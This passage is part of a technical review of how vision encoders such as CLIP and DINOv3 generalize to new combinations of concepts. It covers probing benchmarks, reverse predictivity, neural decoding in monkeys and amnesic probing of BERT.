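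It is less clear that the image features are the problem. The text vector for "broom" may partly match the usual surroundings of brooms. If so, accuracy would drop in strange surroundings even if the image features represented the broom well. This is plausible because a mismatch between text and image features also explained why CLIP failed to match colours to objects in captions.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested CLIP models on Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, two standard sets of captioned photographs, and searched each model's pretraining data for the objects in every test sample. They counted an object as present in a pretraining image only if the caption named it and an image-tagging model also found it. They counted a test combination as new if each of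 its objects occurred in the pretraining data but the objects never occurred together.

The task was to retrieve the photograph that belongs to a caption or the caption that belongs to a photograph. A model succeeded if the right match was among its top ten results. In searches for photographs, 17% to 44% of samples were new combinations, depending on the pretraining data, and CLIP did about as well on them as on familiar ones. In searches for captions, 89% to 98% were new, and CLIP did slightly worse on them.

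Retrieval success depended on how common the individual objects were in the pretraining images. Wiedemer and colleagues measured this with the geometric mean, √(f₁f₂) for two objects with frequencies f₁ and f₂, which a rare object lowers much more than it lowers an ordinary average. If one object occurs in a million images and the other in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. Retrieval improved as the geometric mean rose, for both new and familiar combinations, across several model designs and pretraining collections of 3 million to 400 million images.

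This is fairly good evidence for encoder generalization, but "new" is defined loosely. A photograph of a dog, a frisbee and an umbrella counts as new if the three never occur together, even if every two of them often do. The counting rule also misses objects that captions leave out, so some "new" combinations probably did occur in pretraining pictures. Retrieval can also succeed on the basis of one distinctive object. If only one photograph in the collection shows a giraffe, the giraffe alone is enough to match it to a caption about a giraffe and a bicycle.

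The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Qu and Xie's rarest pairs can be as odd as a muffin on a rifle, while Wiedemer and colleagues' new combinations all come from ordinary photographs. Accuracy may well fall gradually as combinations become stranger, rather than drop suddenly when a combination is missing from pretraining.

### Leaving a cell out of CLIP's own training

Counting is unnecessary if the experimenter builds the pretraining data. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on captioned photographs plus pictures in other styles, such as paintings and clip art. The data form a grid with object classes as rows and styles as columns. They held out sketches of certain classes but kept photographs of those classes in the training data. The table gives accuracy on the held-out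 sketches, again with text vectors as the classifier.

| Pretraining pictures besides photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the held-out classes | 44.3% |

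Training on the held-out classes in several other styles helped a lot, but a model that had trained on sketches of other classes still scored 16 points below one that had also trained on sketches of the held-out classes. So these encoders generalize only partly to new combinations.

Oddly, adding sketches of other classes lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut: if all training sketches show cats or chairs, a model can learn that any sketch is probably a cat or a chair. They replaced these sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, which closes more than half of the 16-point gap. (The replacement sketches came from another collection, so they may differ in other ways too.)

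The shortcut resembles the bias in Abramov's classifier, where new labels showed that the features were better than the classifier's answers. To run a similar check here, an experimenter could freeze these CLIP models, train a linear probe on photographs and paintings of every class, and test it on the held-out sketches. High accuracy would mean that the image features had generalized and the text vectors had not. This would test readout transfer and encoder generalization on the same pictures, with known pretraining data.

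### When the style is new as well

Synthetic test pictures have the opposite problem. Web images may contain almost every ordinary pairing of colour and shape, but few pictures with abstract outlines like those in FunnySprites. If a probe fails on new combinations in FunnySprites, the unfamiliar style may be the reason.

Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP did not generalize to one style, the quick doodles in the Quickdraw collection. Even a model trained on every other style, and on doodles of other classes, failed on doodles of the held-out classes. The network shared few internal features between doodles and other styles. An encoder can hardly use what it learned from photographs of dogs to recognize a doodled dog if the doodle activates different features.

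An unfamiliar style doesn't always cause failure, though. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes a CLIP model whose training images were no more similar to a set of test sketches than ImageNet's photographs are. Judging by models trained on ImageNet, its accuracy on the sketches should have been about 14%, but it was about 30 points higher. Close matches in the training data therefore can't explain all of CLIP's success with sketches.

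Measuring decodability helps separate the effect of style from that of the combination. It isn't conclusive, though, because an unfamiliar style could leave colour and shape decodable while making the features less additive. Drawing the same grid in several styles, from doodles to realistic renderings, would show how much of the loss depends on style.

### Unusual adjectives and nouns

ImageNet-AO is an attempt to find realistic pictures that are new to the encoder. It pairs about 80 adjectives with more than 600 nouns, often in unusual ways. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that its makers had to generate the pictures instead of using photographs, because novel pairs are hard to find in real collections.

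The part that Uselis and colleagues (2026) used has 3,243 images for 6,400 possible pairs. Many pairs have no images and none has more than six, which was too little data to train probes, so they used text vectors instead. These vectors don't depend on any training subset of pairs, so the experiment can't test readout transfer. It tests only whether the encoder and its text network together handle unusual pairs.

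The empty cells also rule out simple averaging, since an adjective's average would depend on which nouns occurred with it. Uselis and colleagues instead used least squares to solve for one vector per adjective and per noun. The system had rank 159, the maximum for 80 adjectives and 80 nouns, so the pairs connected all the words. The link between additivity and accuracy held here too, and the untrained network's R² was below 0.1. A fit with this many free vectors would reach about 0.05 on pure noise, so the untrained features were barely additive.

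In CLIP's large model, the absolute cosine between adjective and noun vectors averaged 0.07, compared with 0.49 in the untrained network. So the right angles found in synthetic scenes also hold approximately in more realistic pictures.

It is uncertain whether the pairs were new to the encoders. Uselis and colleagues argue that the pairs are unlikely to occur in pretraining captions and that ImageNet-AO came out after the CLIP models. The second argument holds for the original CLIP but not for SigLIP 2, which appeared in 2025, a year after ImageNet-AO. Searching the captions of LAION-400M for each pair would give stronger evidence, at least for the encoders trained on it.

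### Benchmarks of real photographs

Compositional zero-shot learning has its own collections of real photographs. MIT-States has 53,000 images of 245 objects in 115 states, such as "sliced". UT-Zappos has 12 types of shoe in 16 materials. *Compositionality with Primitives* (Vaish, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen CLIP and DINOv2 encoders on both, as well as on VAW-CZSL and Clothing16K.

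They averaged the features of all training images with a given attribute, did the same for each object, and picked the attribute and the object whose averages were most similar to a test image's features. They trained no probes, but this method amounts to a linear probe with the averages as its weights. The table gives joint accuracy, the share of images from unseen pairs with both the attribute and the object right.

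| Dataset | CLIP, text vectors | CLIP, averages | DINOv2, averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 13.0% | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| VAW-CZSL | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| UT-Zappos | 29.2% | 22.9% | 16.1% |
| Clothing16K | 91.3% | 95.2% | 44.9% |

"Unseen" here means missing from the images used to compute the averages. CLIP has surely trained on sliced bananas, so these results measure how well the readout transfers to new pairs. The low accuracies are better than they look, because MIT-States has 28,175 possible pairs and guessing would be right 0.004% of the time. If the attribute and the object were equally hard to identify and their errors were independent, a joint accuracy of 11.8% would mean about 34% on each.

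Vaish and colleagues also tried adding an attribute's vector to an object's and matching images against the sum. This should work perfectly if the features are exact sums and the vectors are accurate. On Clothing16K, it lowered CLIP's accuracy to 64%. Either the features are not exact sums or the averages are poor estimates of the concept vectors, and the benchmarks give reasons to suspect the averages.

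### Labels, impossible pairs and backgrounds

Photographs rarely have only one correct adjective. A sliced banana may also be ripe, but only the adjective in its label counts as correct. Some labels are wrong, like the orangutan labelled as a gorilla that Uselis and colleagues found in ImageNet-AO. If 10% of the labels for each of the two concepts were wrong, independently of each other, even perfect probes would have a joint accuracy of only 81%. Wrong labels also lower accuracy on familiar pairs, so the difference in accuracy between familiar and unseen pairs is more informative than either accuracy alone.

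Impossible pairs cause a different problem. A full grid of states and objects includes pairs that no photograph could show, such as a sliced lake, so coverage as a share of the whole grid means little. The list of allowed answers also matters. If it includes only pairs known to exist, recognizing a banana rules out most adjectives, and a probe can get "sliced" right with little evidence of slicing. *Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2021) uses the harder setting, where every pair is a possible answer. But it also adds a bias towards unseen pairs and reports the best result over many values of that bias, which again gives an upper estimate.

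Correlations between attributes and objects distort the averages. Suppose that in the rectangle, nine in ten red training pictures show squares and nine in ten blue ones show circles. The average for red is then (1.4, 1) and the average for blue is (4.6, 4). A red circle at (5, 1) is closer to the blue average, so a classifier that picks the nearest average labels it blue, even though the features are perfectly additive. Least squares would recover the right vectors from the same pictures.

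UT-Zappos has strong correlations of this kind, since many materials occur with only a few types of shoe. Vaish and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on this dataset to the small variance of its features. As evidence, they report that whitening the features raised accuracy with averages from 22.9% to 36.8% for CLIP and from 16.1% to 28.4% for DINOv2. But multiplying all of DINOv2's features by ten would also raise their variance, and it would change no cosine and therefore no answer. Whitening must have helped by changing the relative scale of different directions. Since the same frozen features gave much higher accuracy after whitening, the original figures understate what the encoders represent.

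Backgrounds can create the same correlation without appearing in the labels. Waterbirds tests for this with pictures of land birds and water birds in which the type of bird usually matches the background. Vaish and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With averages instead of text vectors, CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 48.8% to 85.7%. DINOv2's rose only from 42.4% to 49.4%, no better than chance for two kinds of bird, although its average accuracy was 85%.

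## What it means for features to encode a concept

When a probe succeeds, researchers often write that the encoder "encodes" or "represents" the concept. This can mean at least five things, and accuracy on unseen combinations is evidence for only some of them.

| Claim | What it says about colour | Evidence it needs | Does a probe on unseen combinations supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The features contain information about colour | Any probe that beats guessing | Yes, if it beats guessing |
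| Readability | A simple rule extracts colour | An accurate linear probe | Yes, if the probe is linear |
| Transfer | The same rule works in new contexts | Accuracy in contexts missing from training | Yes, for the contexts tested |
| Dominance | Colour accounts for much of the features' variation | A prediction of the features from colour | No |
| Use | A model relies on colour | A change to the features, and its effect on the model's output | No |

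High accuracy on unseen combinations is evidence for presence, readability and transfer. Low accuracy is evidence only against transfer, because a probe trained on every combination might still predict colour perfectly. Dominance and use can't be neatly ranked above the other three, because a model can rely on a concept that explains little of the variance in its features, and most of that variance can come from a concept the model doesn't use.

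Kutluozen and colleagues examined the gap between readability and dominance in October 2026, in the paper that also compared ridge penalties.

### Reading properties from random features

A random feature is a function of the image with randomly chosen parameters, such as the cosine of a random weighted sum of the pixels. An encoder made of such features has learned nothing, but with enough of them, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the image.

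To prove this, Kutluozen and colleagues write the property as a weighted average over all possible settings ω:

z(x) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ_ω(x),

where ψ_ω(x) is the value of the random feature for image x and β(ω) is its weight. An encoder with d random features has a sample of d settings. If a probe gives the i-th feature the weight β(ωᵢ)/d, its output is a sample average, which approaches the full average as d grows. Suppose that no feature is larger than K and that β² averages at most B. The expected squared error is then at most K²B/d for one property and kK²B/d in total for k properties.

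For two properties, each with variance 1, K = 1 and B = 10, an encoder with 1,000 random features allows an expected error of at most 2 × 10/1,000 = 0.02, which is 1% of the properties' total variance. With B = 100,000, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing. B is small for smooth properties and large for those that change abruptly between similar images. The position of a large object is smooth, but the species of an animal probably isn't.

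The untrained DINOv3 encoder fits this pattern. In drawings of a single face, linear probes on its features predicted the face's position, size and skin colour with an R² above 0.85. For the eyes and mouth, R² was at most 0.23, compared with 0.67 to 0.99 after pretraining.

A linear probe can sometimes predict a concept without an encoder. In the scenes with four people and two animals, a linear probe on raw pixels, shrunk to 32 × 32, predicted the positions with an R² of 0.995, compared with 0.91 on pretrained DINOv3 features. So in these scenes, a probe's ability to predict position from an encoder's features isn't evidence that pretraining taught the encoder about position.

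### Perfect readout from a small share of the variance

Kutluozen and colleagues define a much stronger property, which they call a *linear world model*. Let z̃ be the concept values, rescaled so that each has variance 1 and none are correlated. The features form a linear world model if

f(x) = Wz̃(x) + μ + ε(x),

where μ is constant and the residual ε is uncorrelated with z̃ and has at most σ² times the total variance of Wz̃. If σ² is small, the features contain little besides straight-line functions of the concepts. This is stricter than linear factorization, which leaves room for any amount of unlabelled variation within a cell and lets each value of a concept have any vector. In a linear world model, moving an object twice as far has to move the features twice as far.

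Suppose an encoder copies k uncorrelated concept values, each with variance 1, into k of its features. Its other M features each have variance s² and are uncorrelated with the concepts. A linear probe can ignore these M features and read every concept perfectly, so its R² is 1.

Now reverse the task and predict the features from the concepts. The best linear prediction gets the first k features exactly right and can only predict the mean for the other M. The total variance is k + s²M, of which the prediction explains k, so the concepts' share is

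k/(k + s²M).

With 12 concepts in 768 features, M is 756. If s² = 1, the concepts' share is 12/768, or 1.6%. If s² = 0.07, it is 18%, and if s² = 0.01, it is 61%. The same probe is perfect on both familiar and unseen combinations in all three cases, so a probe can transfer even when the concepts' share is small. The projected R² of Uselis and colleagues would also be 1 in all three cases, because the projection discards the M extra features.

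The residual features may still depend on the concepts. For example, if a concept's value z is distributed symmetrically around zero, z² is uncorrelated with z, so it counts as residual even though z determines it.

### Predicting the features from the concepts

Kutluozen and colleagues call the concepts' share *reverse predictivity*, a term from Muzellec and Kar's *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), which compared image models with the brain. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the models predicted the activity of recorded neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' features less well. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions.

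A low reverse R² is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could be. Predictions made from r numbers can vary along at most r directions, so they can't explain more variance than the r strongest directions contain. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the features' principal directions, from largest to smallest, the ceiling is

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r)/(λ₁ + … + λ_d).

For DINOv3's summary token in one of the two drawing styles, the 12 strongest directions account for 60.9% of the variance. The 12 position coordinates explained 21.2% of the variance (reverse R² = 0.212), which is 35% of the maximum they could have explained (0.212/0.609).

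*Spectral concentration* measures whether the strongest directions are the ones that vary with the concepts. Kutluozen and colleagues take the r strongest directions, rescale them to equal variance, and average the share of each direction's variance that the concepts predict. The table gives the results for the mid-sized DINOv3 encoder. The last two rows show correlations between predicted and true positions and use averaged patch tokens, while the other rows use the summary token.

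| Measure | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² (features predict positions) | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² (positions predict features) | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling, one style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation, same drawing style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, other drawing style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The fixed ridge penalty exaggerates the difference in forward R² but hardly affects the reverse results. Pretraining clearly increased the share of variance that positions can predict. The 17 strongest directions in the pretrained encoder were enough to capture 90% of this predictable variance, while untrained copies needed 55 to 59. But with a reverse R² of 0.18, the residual variance is still about 4.6 times as large as the predictable variance, so DINOv3 is far from a linear world model of the positions.

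The untrained encoder may be too weak a baseline. On raw pixels, reverse R² was 0.17 and the positions reached 42% of the ceiling, compared with 0.19 and 31% for DINOv3 when averaged over both styles. So an untrained network loses much of the pixels' alignment with position, while a pretrained one has about as much as the pixels. It is therefore hard to say that pretraining created that alignment.

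From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 encoder tested, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A plausible reason for the drop is that larger encoders represent more information besides the concepts, which is an advantage for most purposes.

### A second drawing style

Transfer between drawing styles is harder to explain by pixel similarity. Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same layouts in two styles, AquaWorld (a dolphin and a turtle) and WestWorld (two horses). They subtracted each style's average features, then trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other.

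The correlation between predicted and true positions fell by about the same amount for both encoders, from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained one and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The animals' positions transferred especially well with the pretrained encoder, with a correlation of about 0.76 across styles, while the untrained encoder's correlation was zero or negative. Kutluozen and colleagues regard this as their best evidence that DINOv3's features are more than a rich set of random functions.

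Correlation ignores errors of scale, however. Measured by R², transfer on the summary token fell as low as −58.8, far worse than always predicting the average position. Rescaling the predictions using half of the images in the new style raised R² to 0.16 for transfer in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for untrained networks. The feature direction that indicates position thus partly carries over, but the original probe would give useless coordinates for images in the new style.

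The evidence from other encoders was weaker. On summary features, CLIP's correlation across styles was 0.34, the same as DINOv2's. But an untrained CLIP reached 0.31 and an untrained DINOv2 only 0.07, so the test shows almost no benefit of pretraining for CLIP. A pretrained ResNet-50 reached 0.27, lower than the 0.46 of its untrained copy.

A new style is a harder test than a new combination because no training picture shows that style. A probe tested on a new combination of colour and shape, such as a red circle, has already trained on other red shapes and on circles of other colours.

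### Single objects and faces

The results change on simpler pictures. The table uses the two measures of dominance to compare two ways of holding out combinations, again for DINOv3. Each cell gives the result for the pretrained encoder, then the untrained one. The first column shows results when a random half of the full combinations is held out. The checkerboard split holds out half of the pairings of two concepts.

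| Dataset | R², random half | R², checkerboard | Reverse R² | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.42 / 0.17 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

Holding out pairings cost the probes almost nothing. This is partly because a checkerboard lets a probe for position or size interpolate.

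On dSprites, the pretrained encoder transfers much better to held-out pairings than the untrained one, but the concepts are less dominant in its features, explaining only 9% of the variance compared with 61% for the untrained encoder. Features can therefore have high reverse R² and poor readout, or the reverse. The untrained features vary almost entirely along one or two directions, which might mostly reflect how much of the picture the object fills. If so, size would predict most of the variance, but the probe could still be unable to recover position or angle.

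On MPI3D, accounting for the ceiling reverses the comparison between encoders. The concepts explain less of the pretrained encoder's variance than of the untrained encoder's, but the pretrained encoder's ceiling is only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for the untrained one. Relative to these ceilings, the concepts explain slightly more of the pretrained encoder's variance.

The comparison between pretrained and untrained encoders can also depend on how the experimenter represents the concepts as numbers. On 3D Shapes, the pretrained encoder's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than the untrained one's with the main encoding, which leaves out unordered concepts and represents cyclic ones with a sine and a cosine. When Kutluozen and colleagues instead numbered the values of every concept, the pretrained encoder's reverse R² was 0.08 higher. They tested two pretrained encoders on three datasets, and the sign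 of the difference was the same under all three encodings in only four of the six combinations.

The experiment on photographs used 20,000 faces from CelebA, which has labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes. In pretrained encoders, 28% to 36% of the attainable variance followed these attributes, compared with 7% to 11% in untrained ones. Spectral concentration was 0.15 to 0.17 in pretrained encoders and 0.02 to 0.03 in untrained ones. DINOv3's summary token and CLIP's image vector both reached 28% of the attainable variance, so they did not differ on this measure.

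### What a low share leaves open

An encoder can represent a concept completely and still have a low reverse R². Suppose it represents an object's angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ), which preserves all the information about the angle. If the angles are spread evenly and the experimenter labels each one with a number from −π to π, a linear prediction from that number explains only 3/π², or about 30%, of the features' variance. If the labels are instead the sine and cosine of each angle, a linear prediction explains all of the variance.

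The circle is also compatible with linear factorization, which gives every angle its own vector. Reverse R² on a complete grid equals the R² of the best additive fit, without whitening or projection, if the labels have a separate yes-or-no entry for every value of every concept. Uselis and colleagues did not report this number for pretrained encoders. The results of Kutluozen and colleagues give only a rough lower limit for it, because most of their labels are numbers on a scale.

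Concepts may occupy regions of feature space rather than lie along lines or simple curves. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes that concepts in DINO's features are convex regions, and that a patch token is a mixture of a few landmarks such as "rabbit" and "brown". Reverse predictivity would capture only part of this structure.

Variance is also a poor guide to importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two yes-or-no properties of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum can compute and a hard one that it can't. The network got both right on new inputs, and its last layer read both in the same way. But the easy property explained more than 50% of the variance in the features and the hard one only about 5%. This was partly because the network learned the easy property first. When the researchers trained it on the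 hard property first, the gap narrowed.

Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They present their measures as necessary conditions for a linear world model of the chosen concepts, so low scores rule out that model but not other kinds of structure. They don't expect a general-purpose encoder to meet the conditions, since representing more than any one list of concepts is useful for its purpose. They recommend methods that can follow a curve for curved codes, and transfer tests or sparse autoencoders for weak or overlapping directions. However, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that an autoencoder trained to reconstruct features reduces its error most by reconstructing those with high variance, so sparse autoencoders may also miss concepts encoded in weak directions.

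Despite these limits, dominance is useful to measure because some methods depend on it. A trained probe can put a large weight on a low-variance direction, but cosine similarity between whole feature vectors weights each direction by its variance. A concept with 2% of the variance therefore has little influence on which images count as similar. This may be why whitening helped so much when Vaish and colleagues classified images by comparing them with averages.

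### The same test in monkeys

Neuroscientists independently drew the distinction between readability and transfer. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in monkeys that saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The rules for all four images changed together, without warning, between two "contexts". This made eight conditions, and the animal could not tell from a single image which context it was in.

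Bernardi and colleagues measured cross-condition generalization performance by training a decoder for context on some of the eight conditions, testing it on the others, and averaging the results over all ways of choosing the training conditions.

This score can be low even when ordinary decoding accuracy is high. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, a linear decoder identified the context with about 90% accuracy but performed at chance on new conditions. In another prefrontal area, shortly before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 90%, but accuracy on new conditions was about 80%.

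Bernardi and colleagues also tested whether these measures were related to behaviour. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, generalization across conditions was significantly lower in all three brain areas, by 7 to 11 percentage points. Ordinary decoding also fell, by 5 to 7 points, but the uncertainty was about two to three times as large and the drop was not significant. The data therefore don't show that errors affect generalization more than decoding, which would have been a reason to think that transfer is more closely related to use than readability is.

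Bernardi and colleagues found clearer evidence in a simulated network trained on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A linear decoder could learn every one of them from the last hidden layer, but only the two trained divisions generalized to new digits above chance. In this case, generalization distinguished the concepts the network had learned to report from the other divisions a decoder could learn.

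They define chance differently from most vision studies. They compare the real scores with scores from conditions placed at random locations, which removes all similarity between conditions. An untrained vision network is a harder baseline to beat because it preserves much of the similarity in the pixels.

### Decodable and used

Neither transfer nor dominance shows that a model relies on a concept. A probe learns its own weights after the encoder's training has finished, and those weights may pick out directions that nothing else uses. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of probing. To test whether the model uses a concept, researchers have to change the features and measure the effect on the model's output.

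In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property on the features of BERT, a language model that predicts words. They removed the directions the probe used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe could do no better than always predicting the most common label. Then they passed the altered features to BERT's word predictor.

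| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | BERT, property removed | BERT, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

BERT's accuracy with intact features was 94%. Probes could read both part-of-speech and phrase information well, but only removing the part-of-speech information harmed the predictions. Removing any 264 of 768 directions destroys some information, so it is essential to compare the result with removing random directions. The result also depends on the task. In this test, BERT's input included the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid them, as in BERT's original training, removing the phrase information lowered accuracy by about one point.

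Random directions are an imperfect control. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) notes that random directions with high variance can hide a real effect, presumably because removing them also does a lot of damage. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), which removes properties from models of brain recordings, also repeats the removal with shuffled labels and uses another probe to check what remains.

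Removing a concept from an image may not remove it from the features. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) replaced the pixels of selected concepts, such as the sea in pictures of ships, and the models still gave the original class for 96% of the altered images. The features still pointed partly along the vectors for the missing concepts, because the encoders had inferred them from the rest of the scene. The models could therefore have relied on those concepts even when the class didn't change.

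Removing a direction from the features may not fully remove a concept, because nonlinear layers may still recover it when a linear probe no longer can. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) therefore separately measures whether a probe can still decode a visual cue, how well the classifier performs, and how far the classifier's prediction remains from the one it gives without the cue.

### An encoder without a task

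BERT predicts words, so one can test whether changing its features changes its predictions. DINO has no comparable output once the head used in training is removed. One could change an early layer and measure the effect on later ones, but this would only show that the encoder uses a concept to compute its features. Whether a concept in the final features, such as colour, is used depends on the task they are applied to. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports that different tasks draw on different families of concepts in DINO's features. Segmentation relies on boundary concepts, and depth estimation relies on three families of visual depth cues.

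CLIP comes with a fixed readout, its text vectors. If w is the vector for a phrase, the image's score is w·z. Removing a direction u of length one from the features lowers the score by (w·u)(u·z). If w is at right angles to u, the removal has no effect, however accurately a probe can read the concept along u. (CLIP also rescales its features to length one, which this formula ignores.)

In the earlier rectangle, a red circle is at (5, 1) and a blue circle is at (5, 4), where the second axis encodes colour. A "circle" classifier with weights (1, 0) scores both at 5, and removing the colour axis doesn't change this. With weights (1, 0.5), the scores are 5.5 and 7, and removing the colour axis makes both 5. Colour is equally decodable from the features in both cases, but only the second classifier's scores depend on it.

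This formula also limits what some experiments can show. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) splits CLIP's class scores into contributions from learned concepts. Removing the ten most influential concepts lowered the score for the predicted class much more than removing ten random ones. Because the score is a sum, removing its largest terms must lower it more than removing random terms. The experiment therefore confirms that the score was split correctly, but it provides less evidence about whether the concepts mean what their names suggest.

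CLIP's failure to match colours with objects is a clear example of information that can be decoded from a model's features but that the model doesn't use. On the PUG:SPAR dataset, Koishigarina and colleagues found that linear probes identified each object's attribute with 99% accuracy, whether they were applied to image features or caption features. But when CLIP compared the two kinds of features to choose between a correct caption and a swapped one, it was right only 51% of the time. The image and text encoders both preserve the pairing of attributes with objects, but the dot product between their outputs makes almost no use of it.

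A similar experiment could test whether CLIP uses the colour directions on unseen combinations. The experimenter would estimate these directions from the training cells alone, remove them from the features of held-out red circles, and check whether CLIP could still classify the colour using its text vectors. Its shape classifications should stay the same, though they might change slightly even if shape and colour are separate concepts, because the directions overlap. If a shape direction has a cosine of 0.1 with a colour direction, removing the colour direction also removes 1% of the shape direction's squared length. With a cosine of 0.32, the average in the untrained network of Uselis and colleagues, it removes 10%.
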